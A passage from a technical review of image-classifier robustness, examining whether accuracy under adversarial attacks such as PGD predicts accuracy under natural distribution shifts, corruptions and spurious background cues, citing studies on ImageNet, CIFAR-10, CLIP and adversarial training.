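ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, is the more interesting exception. One network trained on PGD images beat the baseline by 22.7 points (ρ) and its own counterpart without the intervention by 5.7 points (τ). A second network, trained with AdvProp, which also uses adversarial images, had a ρ of 7.5 points and reached 57.8% accuracy, the highest of any model trained without extra data.

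The attacks alone may not explain the first of these results, because the network also had layers for removing noise from its internal features. Taori and colleagues mention both as possible reasons. Across all the models they compared, effective robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of only 0.30 with robustness to attacks. Some models trained on more data did even better, with a ρ of up to 29.1 points, although their training images may have included paintings and drawings. Separating these explanations takes experiments that change only the training.

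### 31,000 fine-tuned networks

Most people who use an image classifier fine-tune a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch on ImageNet. Fine-tuning means continuing the network's training on their own images. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) looked for good predictors of accuracy under shift in this setting.

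The study used nine pretrained networks and 36 datasets grouped into ten tasks. Within a task, the classes stay the same while the images change. In the DomainNet task, for example, the same kinds of objects appear as photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. Fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on another gave 172 pairs of original and shifted test sets. The study fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, varying the learning rate, data augmentation and number of training examples.

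For each network, they averaged the error under Auto-PGD at two ℓ2 perturbation sizes, 0.001 and 0.02. Their other measures included clean error, error on synthetic corruptions, and how well the network's confidence matched its accuracy.

Pooling the pairs of test sets would have created false trends. Suppose all networks score about 95% on clean images and 90% on shifted ones in an easy task, and about 60% and 40% in a hard one. Plotted together, the two clusters suggest a strong relationship between clean and shifted accuracy, even if there is none within either task. Wenzel and colleagues therefore calculated a rank correlation within each pair and averaged the results, giving every task the same weight.

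Of the measures that need only images from the original source, clean error best predicted error under natural shift, with an average correlation of 0.49. Error on corrupted images had a correlation of 0.44. The researchers then fitted a line from clean error to shifted error and checked whether each measure could predict how far a network's shifted error was from that line, a quantity much like effective robustness. The score for corruptions fell to 0.01. Error under attack was a weaker predictor than clean error, and clean accuracy fully explained its correlation with shifted error, so it added little or nothing to the prediction.

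A factor analysis led to the same conclusion. This method explains correlations among many measurements using a few hidden variables, and four were enough for the 16 measurements in the study. Clean error, error under attack and error on corruptions all varied with the first. The second was related only to measurements on naturally shifted images and had almost no relation to error under attack. The other two mainly reflected how well confidence matched accuracy and how evenly a network treated different groups of images.

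Error under attack did correlate highly with error on computed corruptions, so it is useful to someone concerned about noise or blur. It also carried over from original to shifted images better than the other measures did. A network that resists attacks on ordinary pictures tends to resist them on shifted pictures too. Li and colleagues measure this kind of robustness in *OODRobustBench*. The best predictor of accuracy on a natural shift was accuracy on other naturally shifted images.

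Wenzel and colleagues also found that clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift less reliably than the ImageNet results suggest. In some pairs, such as clip art to sketches, shifted accuracy rose steadily with clean accuracy. In others, networks with nearly identical clean accuracy differed widely on the shifted images, all the networks failed on them, or the two accuracies showed no clear relationship. Shifted accuracy never fell systematically as clean accuracy rose.

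The attacks in this study were extremely weak, which limits what it can show. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.02 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by about 1/76 of the step between adjacent values in an 8-bit image file. It is also about a tenth of the length of Bar-Shalom and colleagues' strongest FGSM perturbations. Error under such a small attack may stay close to clean error and so add little information. The fine-tuning also did not include adversarial training, so the networks may not have differed much in their resistance to attacks. Taori and colleagues used larger attacks and included adversarially trained models, and their results for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet agree with this study's results.

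Averaging over tasks could also hide differences between them. For instance, models whose confidence agreed well with their accuracy tended to be more accurate under shift on wildlife photographs from Terra Incognita, but less accurate on a set of satellite images. If error under attack were also a useful guide to accuracy under shift on some tasks and a misleading one on others, the average could still be close to zero. Even so, a measure that works only on an unknown subset of shifts isn't much use for predicting accuracy under a new one.

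### Error predictors tried on attacked images

If attacked images were just harsher versions of other shifted images, a method that estimates error on one kind should work on the other. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tests this while studying how to estimate a classifier's error on unlabelled images.

The Projection Norm method first uses the classifier to label the new images. It then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained network on the new images with those labels, and another copy on ordinary training images for reference. The Projection Norm is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights. A larger distance suggests that the new images are less like the training data and that the classifier's error on them is higher. Simpler methods use only the classifier's outputs, such as its average confidence.

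The Projection Norm and average confidence both predicted error well on the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Averaged over three networks, the Projection Norm explained 93.5% of the variation in error and average confidence explained 90.4%. The researchers then fitted a line relating each score to the true error on CIFAR-10-C and used it to predict the error on test images attacked with 20-step PGD.

At the largest perturbation size, ε = 8, the true error was 100%. The Projection Norm predicted 28.1%, and every other method predicted an error below 0%. A straight-line fit can give a negative error because it has no lower bound. PGD increases the loss, which tends to make the network confident in a wrong class, so a method that uses confidence as a sign of accuracy will predict very low error on the attacked images.

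A relationship that held across 18 kinds of corruption and five severities did not hold on attacked images. Yu and colleagues used no natural shifts in this experiment and didn't try predicting in the other direction, from attacks to corruptions. Their experiment does show that heavier corruption and stronger attack can't be placed on a single scale of difficulty.

### Models trained on images from the web

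Many image classifiers now build on models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify a picture without training on ImageNet's labels by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the best match. Such models do unusually well on natural shifts. If robustness to natural shifts and robustness to attacks were correlated, these models should also resist small adversarial perturbations.

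Accuracy under attack doesn't appear to predict accuracy under natural shift. The Instagram model in the table above was early evidence of this, with a clean accuracy of 85% and an average of 24% under attack. EfficientNet-B5, trained only on ImageNet, had 35% accuracy under the same attacks.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. They measured adversarial robustness with FGSM and PGD, and AutoAttack gave similar results. They tested robustness to new kinds of image on ImageNet-R, plus a set of sketches and three sets of computer-altered pictures. Models that learn from images and text together did well on these. Training on the larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, improved nearly every quality but made transformers less robust to FGSM and PGD.

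Adversarial training, by contrast, improved their scores both under attack and on the new kinds of images, while lowering clean accuracy. Hesse and colleagues divide each score by clean accuracy, so their figures aren't the same as effective robustness. More accurate standard models tend to keep a larger share of their accuracy, so dividing by clean accuracy probably doesn't explain why these less accurate models scored better. The result fits the ImageNet-R exception better than the ImageNetV2 results.

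*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) finds that fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial images reduces its sensitivity to small pixel changes by orders of magnitude, and suggests that this is the main way such models become robust. It also argues that the lower sensitivity makes the image encoder less expressive, so CLIP loses some of what it learned from the web. The paper therefore advises caution about relying on adversarial fine-tuning alone.

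Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found signs of that loss. They tested 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks, on unusual but unattacked images. On ImageNet-A, the six robust versions averaged 34.17%, below standard CLIP. They also did worse, scoring 31.6%, on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading written labels stuck to them. SigLIP2, a newer model from the same broad family as CLIP, did best overall.

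Jia and colleagues ran no FGSM or PGD attacks, and they compared groups of models that may differ in size and design. They describe the robust models' ImageNet accuracy as comparable to standard CLIP's in one place, but say in another that such models often lose accuracy on standard benchmarks. Without a correction for clean accuracy, it is hard to know how much of the gap on ImageNet-A is a loss of robustness. Still, choosing the CLIP version that best resists attacks would have meant choosing one that does worse on the ImageNet-A photographs.

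The size of CLIP's advantage on natural shifts is uncertain because effective robustness depends on which test set is used to measure clean accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. With ImageNet as the clean test set, the YFCC models seemed to have higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2. With a test set made from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly scored higher. Each group looked robust when its clean accuracy was measured on images unlike its own training data, because this lowered its clean accuracy and therefore the accuracy it was predicted to have under shift.

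The remedy they propose is to predict shifted accuracy from two clean accuracies at once, x and y, one for each source of training data:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b$$

The weights and the constant b come from a regression over many models. In a comparison of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, this method reduced the ImageNet models' average ρ from 3.91 points to 0.56. CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models also shrank. CLIP still classifies the same number of shifted images correctly, but a study relating attacks to effective robustness could give misleading results if its models were trained on very different data.

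### Transformers and convolutional networks

Comparing network designs is another way to check whether robustness to attacks predicts robustness to natural shift. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image. A transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called self-attention to combine information from each patch with information from all the others.

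Early comparisons suggested that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, but the two were usually trained differently. Bai and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, DeiT-S, and a ResNet-50 of similar capacity with the same optimiser, schedule and image augmentation. According to the summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the two models were indistinguishable under PGD and AutoAttack. The transformer still did better on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and a version of ImageNet with altered textures, and further experiments pointed to self-attention as the reason.

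This is a cleaner comparison than a correlation over hundreds of assorted models. Two networks with the same accuracy under attack had different accuracy under shift, so the attack results couldn't have shown which to choose. But only one of the three test sets, ImageNet-A, is natural, and its filter puts a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

The fine-tuned networks in Wenzel and colleagues' study show a similar gap. A ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B both had an average clean error of 12.4%, but on shifted images the ResNet-50's error was 40.6% and ViT-B's was 38.4%. ViT-B was pretrained on more images, so its design may not be the reason for its lower error. Such differences can also go the other way, as they did for the small transformer in Bar-Shalom and colleagues' tests.

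### What a correlation across models can't show

A correlation between two kinds of robustness doesn't mean that improving one will improve the other. Gu and colleagues found a high correlation between robustness to colour changes and robustness on video. But Taori and colleagues tested a model trained on images with altered colour saturation, and the training barely helped on video. The model's accuracy fell only 1% under saturation changes, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. On video it fell 18%, compared with 19% for the ordinary model.

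An intervention can help even when the overall correlation is near zero, because a few models can gain a lot while most gain nothing. The PGD-trained network with a ρ of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, for example, belongs to a group of models whose overall correlation was 0.30.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. On ImageNet-R, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with effective robustness across all the models with interventions or extra data, but 0.76 across those with interventions other than adversarial training. The high correlations for video frames are similarly sensitive to the choice of models, because adversarially trained models form a distinct group that does well both under attack and on nearby frames. A strong correlation can come largely from the gap between that group and the rest, in which case it is of little use for ranking two standard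 models.

Predicting accuracy under natural shift is even harder with only one network and one accuracy curve. A correlation of 0.30 means that one measure explains 9% of the variation in the other. Even the correlation of 0.84, which applies only to video frames a fraction of a second apart, leaves about 29% unexplained. For photographs from a new source, the case most people have in mind, the measured correlations were −0.04 and −0.19.

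## Does training against the attacks help under other shifts?

Researchers can train the same network on the same images with and without adversarial attacks, then compare the two versions under another shift. This is a cleaner test than a correlation across models. If the same weakness caused errors under attacks and other shifts, adversarial training should reduce both kinds of error.

Whether adversarial training helps depends on the shift. On CIFAR-10, training on small adversarial perturbations makes a network much more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on foggy and low-contrast ones. Adversarial training has done little to improve accuracy on new kinds of photograph, and it can make a network rely more on backgrounds.

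### Corruptions and the size of the training perturbation

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ perturbation sizes. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% after ordinary training, 82.7% after adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% after adversarial training at the usual 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 therefore did worst of the three on corrupted images, although it would almost certainly be the most accurate of them under an attack at 8/255.

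Several earlier papers concluded that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions. According to Kireev and colleagues, those papers used published robust networks without adjusting the perturbation size. Ford and colleagues did find a gain at 8/255, but with a wider network and different training settings.

Accuracy also rises and then falls as the ℓ2 perturbations used in training get larger, and the best size varies between corruptions. All figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10-C.

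| Corruption | Standard | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
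| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average performance was best at ε = 0.1, a fifth of the usual size for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Performance on fog and contrast got worse at every size tested.

Yi and colleagues, whose theorem links robustness within a small radius to accuracy under nearby shifts, found a similar pattern with a ResNet-34. As they increased the size of the ℓ∞ training perturbations from 0.0625/255 to 16/255, accuracy on every group of corruptions rose and then fell. They attribute this to a trade-off in which larger perturbations make the network more robust but lower its clean accuracy. In their account, the loss of clean accuracy is very small at first but eventually outweighs the gain in robustness. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, training with perturbations of 2/255 raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 73.8%.

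Adversarial training also helps against corruptions much larger than the perturbations used in training. The average ℓ2 distance between a clean image and its corrupted version ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change, so even the smallest average is over four times the best training radius. The equality between attacks and shifted distributions provides no guarantee at these distances. Kireev and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to the noise geometry described by Ford and colleagues, in which moving the nearest error farther away also reduces errors under much larger random noise.

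Training directly on noise is an alternative, but the network can overfit to one noise level. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to every training image, the network's loss was lowest on images with nearly that much noise and higher on images with less. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%. Adding stronger noise, with σ = 0.1, to only half of the images in each batch gave 85.0%. Adversarial training avoids this overfitting because it penalises the worst point anywhere inside the radius. The noise-trained networks also had an advantage in this comparison, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

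AugMix works better against corruptions than adversarial training does. It trains on mixtures of ordinary image alterations, without any attacks, and reached 86.6%. Combining it with a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's internal features raised this to 88.5%, so the two methods seem to fix partly different errors.

The gains nearly vanished on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% after ordinary training, 47.7% after ℓ∞ training and 48.4% after ℓ2 training, even with the best perturbation size the researchers found for each norm. Differences this small could come partly from chance variation between training runs.

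### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the split by spatial frequency. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine detail. For a corruption C, they measured the share of the change that lies at high frequencies:

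$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

The filter H keeps only high frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a natural image. Many kinds of blur remove fine detail, so they also act mostly at high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues then added single wave patterns with a fixed L2 norm to CIFAR-10 images. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest. With random noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

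Adversarial training therefore seems to teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns. To check this, Yin and colleagues trained another network without attacks but with a filter in front that removed fine detail from every image.

| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Fine detail filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
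| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

The filter reproduced the pattern of gains and losses and had a better average than adversarial training. This is good evidence that much of the benefit on corrupted images comes from ignoring fine detail, which a model can do without resisting attacks.

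Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the method of averaging. It raised mean accuracy by almost four points, but mean corruption error, the usual score for these benchmarks, got 8% worse. That score divides the error on each corruption by the standard network's error before averaging. On brightened images, for example, the error rose by only eight points, from 5.1% to 13.0%, but that is a ratio of about 2.6.

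Frequency alone doesn't explain robustness to fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at each frequency, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, because natural images hold most of their content at low frequencies.

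Yi and colleagues offer another explanation, arguing that fog, contrast and brightness changes rescale the pixel values, so a given perturbation becomes larger relative to what remains of the picture. Training with smaller perturbations should therefore suit these corruptions better. In Kireev and colleagues' results, smaller perturbations did less harm, but for fog and contrast, training without perturbations worked best.

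Yi and colleagues' ImageNet-C results seem to contradict both explanations, since ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy from 6% to 37% on fog and from 4% to 32% on contrast. But the starting figures are hard to believe. Their standard network had 74% clean accuracy, and a slightly more accurate ResNet-50 tested by Yin and colleagues scored 57% on fog and 44% on contrast. Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, without the compression in the published files, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

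Two PGD accuracy curves on the same plot can measure sensitivity to perturbations of quite different frequencies. PGD perturbations against the standard network had much more high-frequency content than natural images, while those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies.

### New photographs and renditions

Kireev and colleagues also tested their 100-class ImageNet networks on the matching classes of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

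| Training | Clean | ImageNet-A classes | ImageNet-R classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 86.5% | 5.0% | 33.2% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 86.3% | 5.5% | 33.2% |
| Fast PAT | 71.5% | 5.4% | 34.6% |

Training with the small perturbations that helped on corrupted images made no difference to accuracy on renditions and slightly lowered it on ImageNet-A. These networks had gained little on corrupted images, so the results are a weak test of whether a large gain there would carry over to the other two shifts.

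Fast PAT, in the last row, is adversarial training that limits perturbations by a learned measure of visual similarity. It lowered clean accuracy by 15 points but still scored slightly higher than the standard network on ImageNet-R. This fits an exception that Taori and colleagues found, in which a PGD-trained network did unusually well on the same dataset. But that network was larger and had been trained by other researchers, so the training method may not be the whole reason.

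### Backgrounds and other spurious features

A classifier can learn cues that appear with a class in the training images but aren't part of the object, such as water behind a duck. Researchers call these cues spurious features. Core features are the parts that determine the label. A natural shift often breaks the link between a spurious feature and the class.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. They start with a linear model that predicts a number from features following a Gaussian distribution. If s is the model's root-mean-square error without an attack and θ its weights, the average squared error under the worst perturbation of size ε is

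$$\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)s^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,s+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

Adversarial training therefore has to keep both the ordinary error and the size of the weights small. The norm q used to measure that size depends on the attack. It is the Euclidean length of the weights for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious one are almost interchangeable in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each. An ℓ2 attack can move the prediction by ε in the first case but only 0.71ε in the second, because the attacker has to split a perturbation of limited length between two features. The model therefore gains robustness by using the spurious feature. An ℓ∞ attack can move the prediction by ε in both cases, so splitting the weight doesn't help. But using the spurious feature does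 help if it varies over a larger range. If its values are three times as large, the model can rely on it alone with a weight of one third, and the attacker can move the prediction by only ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two sizes of ResNet, two norms and five perturbation sizes per norm. One test used ImageNet-9, which puts objects from nine broad classes on new backgrounds, and measured how much accuracy drops when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger drop than the standard ones, compared with five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 perturbations lost 18.9% of its accuracy, against 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

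The researchers found the same difference between norms on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of the training birds appear on a matching background, land or water. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer. All ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than the standard network did, as did six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks.

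Moayeri and colleagues' evidence from unaltered photographs is less direct than their evidence from composite pictures, which isolate the background much better. As adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell faster. They attribute the extra loss to ObjectNet's unfamiliar backgrounds. However, ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, and less accurate standard models also tend to keep a smaller share of their accuracy under shift.

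In a further experiment, a spurious feature raised accuracy under attack. The researchers gave CIFAR-10 images a slight tint, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained ResNet-18s on them in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the higher the accuracy under attack on test images with the same tints. The difference in accuracy between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. Someone choosing a network only by its accuracy under attack would therefore pick the one trained with the strongest spurious cue.

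### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the network and the perturbations keep changing together, so they replaced it with a two-stage procedure. They fitted a linear classifier to clean data, perturbed every training example once against that classifier, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They tested both classifiers on clean data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

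Each example has a core feature that always agrees with its label and a spurious feature that agrees with probability ζ. Each feature has two possible values, and each value has its own Gaussian distribution, with the two centred on opposite sides of zero. A feature's separability is the distance between these centres relative to the spread, and greater separability makes the feature easier to use.

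Averages give a rough idea of why ℓ∞ perturbations can help. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, and the spurious feature averages 1.2 when it agrees with the label and −1.2 when it doesn't. If the spurious feature agrees 70% of the time, its overall average is 0.48. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 lowers both averages by the same amount, so the core feature loses 10% of its signal and the spurious one loses 21%. The second classifier would then tend to rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature agrees 95% of the time, its average is 1.08 and it loses only 9%, so the perturbation favors the spurious feature instead.

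The full analysis shows the same pattern. When the spurious correlation is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy on the balanced test data over a wide range of separabilities. When it is very strong, they help only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one, and they can reduce accuracy if the spurious feature is easier to separate. ℓ2 perturbations give no consistent benefit because they move each feature in proportion to its weight, while ℓ∞ perturbations move all features equally.

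Wang and colleagues confirmed these predictions only on synthetic data with two features, using linear classifiers. Ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave similar results on this data. They didn't test photographs, where it is difficult to measure how separable a background or an animal's shape is. The main analysis also used tiny perturbations, with an ε of 0.01 and centres between 0.5 and 3 from zero. Their result fits the weaker and less regular effect of ℓ∞ training in Moayeri and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't let us predict the direction of the effect on a particular image dataset.

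### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give an account of what adversarial training removes. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

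$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

For example, suppose an attack can lower each of two features' average agreement with the label by 0.2. A feature that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.3 and is robust. One that starts at 0.1 falls to −0.1 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy on clean images.

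Two experiments on CIFAR-10 support the idea that such non-robust features exist and matter. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set containing mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until that network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. They gave the result the original's label and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. The new network, which is the one in the earlier iteration sweep, resisted attacks fairly well even though it had never trained on any. When they built the images from a standard network's features instead, a network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness to attacks.

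For the second experiment, they picked a random target class for each image, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs called ships and frogs called trucks. A network trained on it still did well on the original, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help to identify the classes in ordinary photographs.

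The account doesn't directly predict what happens under natural shift, because a feature can resist small perturbations without being reliable in new places, and vice versa. A grassy background is robust to a change of 8/255, but it misleads a classifier when the cow is on a beach. A faint texture in the cow's coat might be easy for an attack to erase, yet still be present on the beach. Adversarial training discourages a network from using the texture but not the grass. On this reading, it should help when a shift destroys faint patterns, as noise and blur do, and hurt when a shift changes the robust features that the network now depends on. The results for corruptions and swapped backgrounds are consistent with this.

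In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial training. They used seven methods and six datasets to fine-tune a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, producing 231 models. On five of the datasets, they repeatedly measured accuracy under 15-step PGD at 1/255. On the sixth, DomainNet, they trained on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested on the others.

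On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, four of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. Accuracy on DomainNet's unseen styles instead rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that later in training, models learn predictive but non-robust features, which an attack can exploit but which do little harm when the style changes.

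The attacks weren't run on DomainNet, so the two curves come from different datasets and can only be compared indirectly. The fine-tuning methods also ranked differently on the two tests. Updating all the weights gave the best accuracy on unseen styles, about 73%, but its balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack was worse than the average of the seven methods on all five attacked datasets.

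## Combining attacks with other tests of distribution shift

An accuracy curve under FGSM or PGD supports claims about a classifier's robustness to small input changes computed to mislead it. Claims about fog, new cameras or determined attackers require other tests. Writing down the claim before choosing tests makes it easier to see which ones are needed and what resources they will take.

| Claim about an ImageNet classifier | Tests it needs | Main cost |
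|---|---|---|
| Tiny worst-case changes rarely alter its answer | PGD at several sizes, then AutoAttack | Up to about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image for AutoAttack |
| An attacker would find it hard to fool | The same, plus attacks adapted to the whole system and attacks outside the ℓp norms | Expert time |
| It tolerates noise, blur and bad weather | ImageNet-C, with a result for each corruption | 3.75 million forward passes |
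| It works on photographs from new sources | Labelled photographs from several such sources | Collecting and labelling |
| It resists attacks on photographs from new sources | Attacks on those photographs | A full attack for every test set |

Testing a classifier on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C takes fewer forward passes than a single 100-step PGD attack on the ImageNet validation set, and no backward passes. Each corruption needs its own result because an average can hide a gain on noise and a loss on fog.

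Testing on images from new sources takes very little computation, and nearly all the work is in finding photographs and labelling them correctly. About 2,400 images are enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points or less. Dollar Street, which *STAMP* (2026) uses to test for shifts in geography and income, has 1,600 images, so its margin is at most 2.5 points. Several sources are better than one, since Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other naturally shifted images was the best predictor of accuracy on a natural shift.

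### Between the average and the worst case

Testing with random noise measures average accuracy, while PGD looks for the single worst change. Some robustness claims fall between the average and the worst case. For example, sensor noise in a camera isn't aimed at a classifier's weak points, but the camera's owner may still want the right answer on almost every shot. A chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers probabilistic robustness, which balances average and worst-case performance.

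A simple measure of this kind counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier errs on no more than a share q of its random perturbations δ:

$$\mathrm{acc}_q=P_{(x,y)}\Big(P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\le q\Big)$$

Suppose a classifier errs on 0.5% of the noisy copies of every image. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, its worst-case accuracy is 0%, and its accuracy is 100% if q, the share of errors tolerated per image, is 1%. Which figure matters depends on whether someone is choosing the noise.

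An evaluator can estimate the score at q = 1% by drawing 300 perturbations of each image and counting the images with no errors. An image with a true error rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of producing no errors in 300 draws. Testing 5,000 images this way takes 1.5 million forward passes. The result applies only to the kind of perturbation drawn, so recorded sensor noise or small rotations may be more useful than random changes to every pixel value.

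### Attacks outside the ℓp norms

An attacker doesn't have to keep every pixel value within 4/255 of the original. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, later expanded) presents nineteen attacks that change images in other ways, eighteen of them new. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses eight of these attacks, which overlay wood grain, coloured polygons, snow or a patterned noise called Gabor noise; warp or pixelate the image; shift its colour channels in horizontal bars; or alter its JPEG encoding.

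Each attack is a function A that takes an image x and a set of adjustable controls δ:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

PGD then adjusts the controls instead of the pixels. In the snow attack, for example, it changes the intensity of individual snowflakes. Because ε limits how much the controls can change, the same ε can produce very different amounts of visible change in two attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues set three strengths for each attack and mainly report results for the middle one, after a study with human viewers to check that the pictures keep their meaning.

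The UA2 score is the average accuracy under the eight attacks. An attacker who can choose among the eight will do more damage than this average suggests, so the table also gives each model's lowest accuracy under any single attack.

| Model | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞, 4/255 | UA2 | Most damaging of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
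| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

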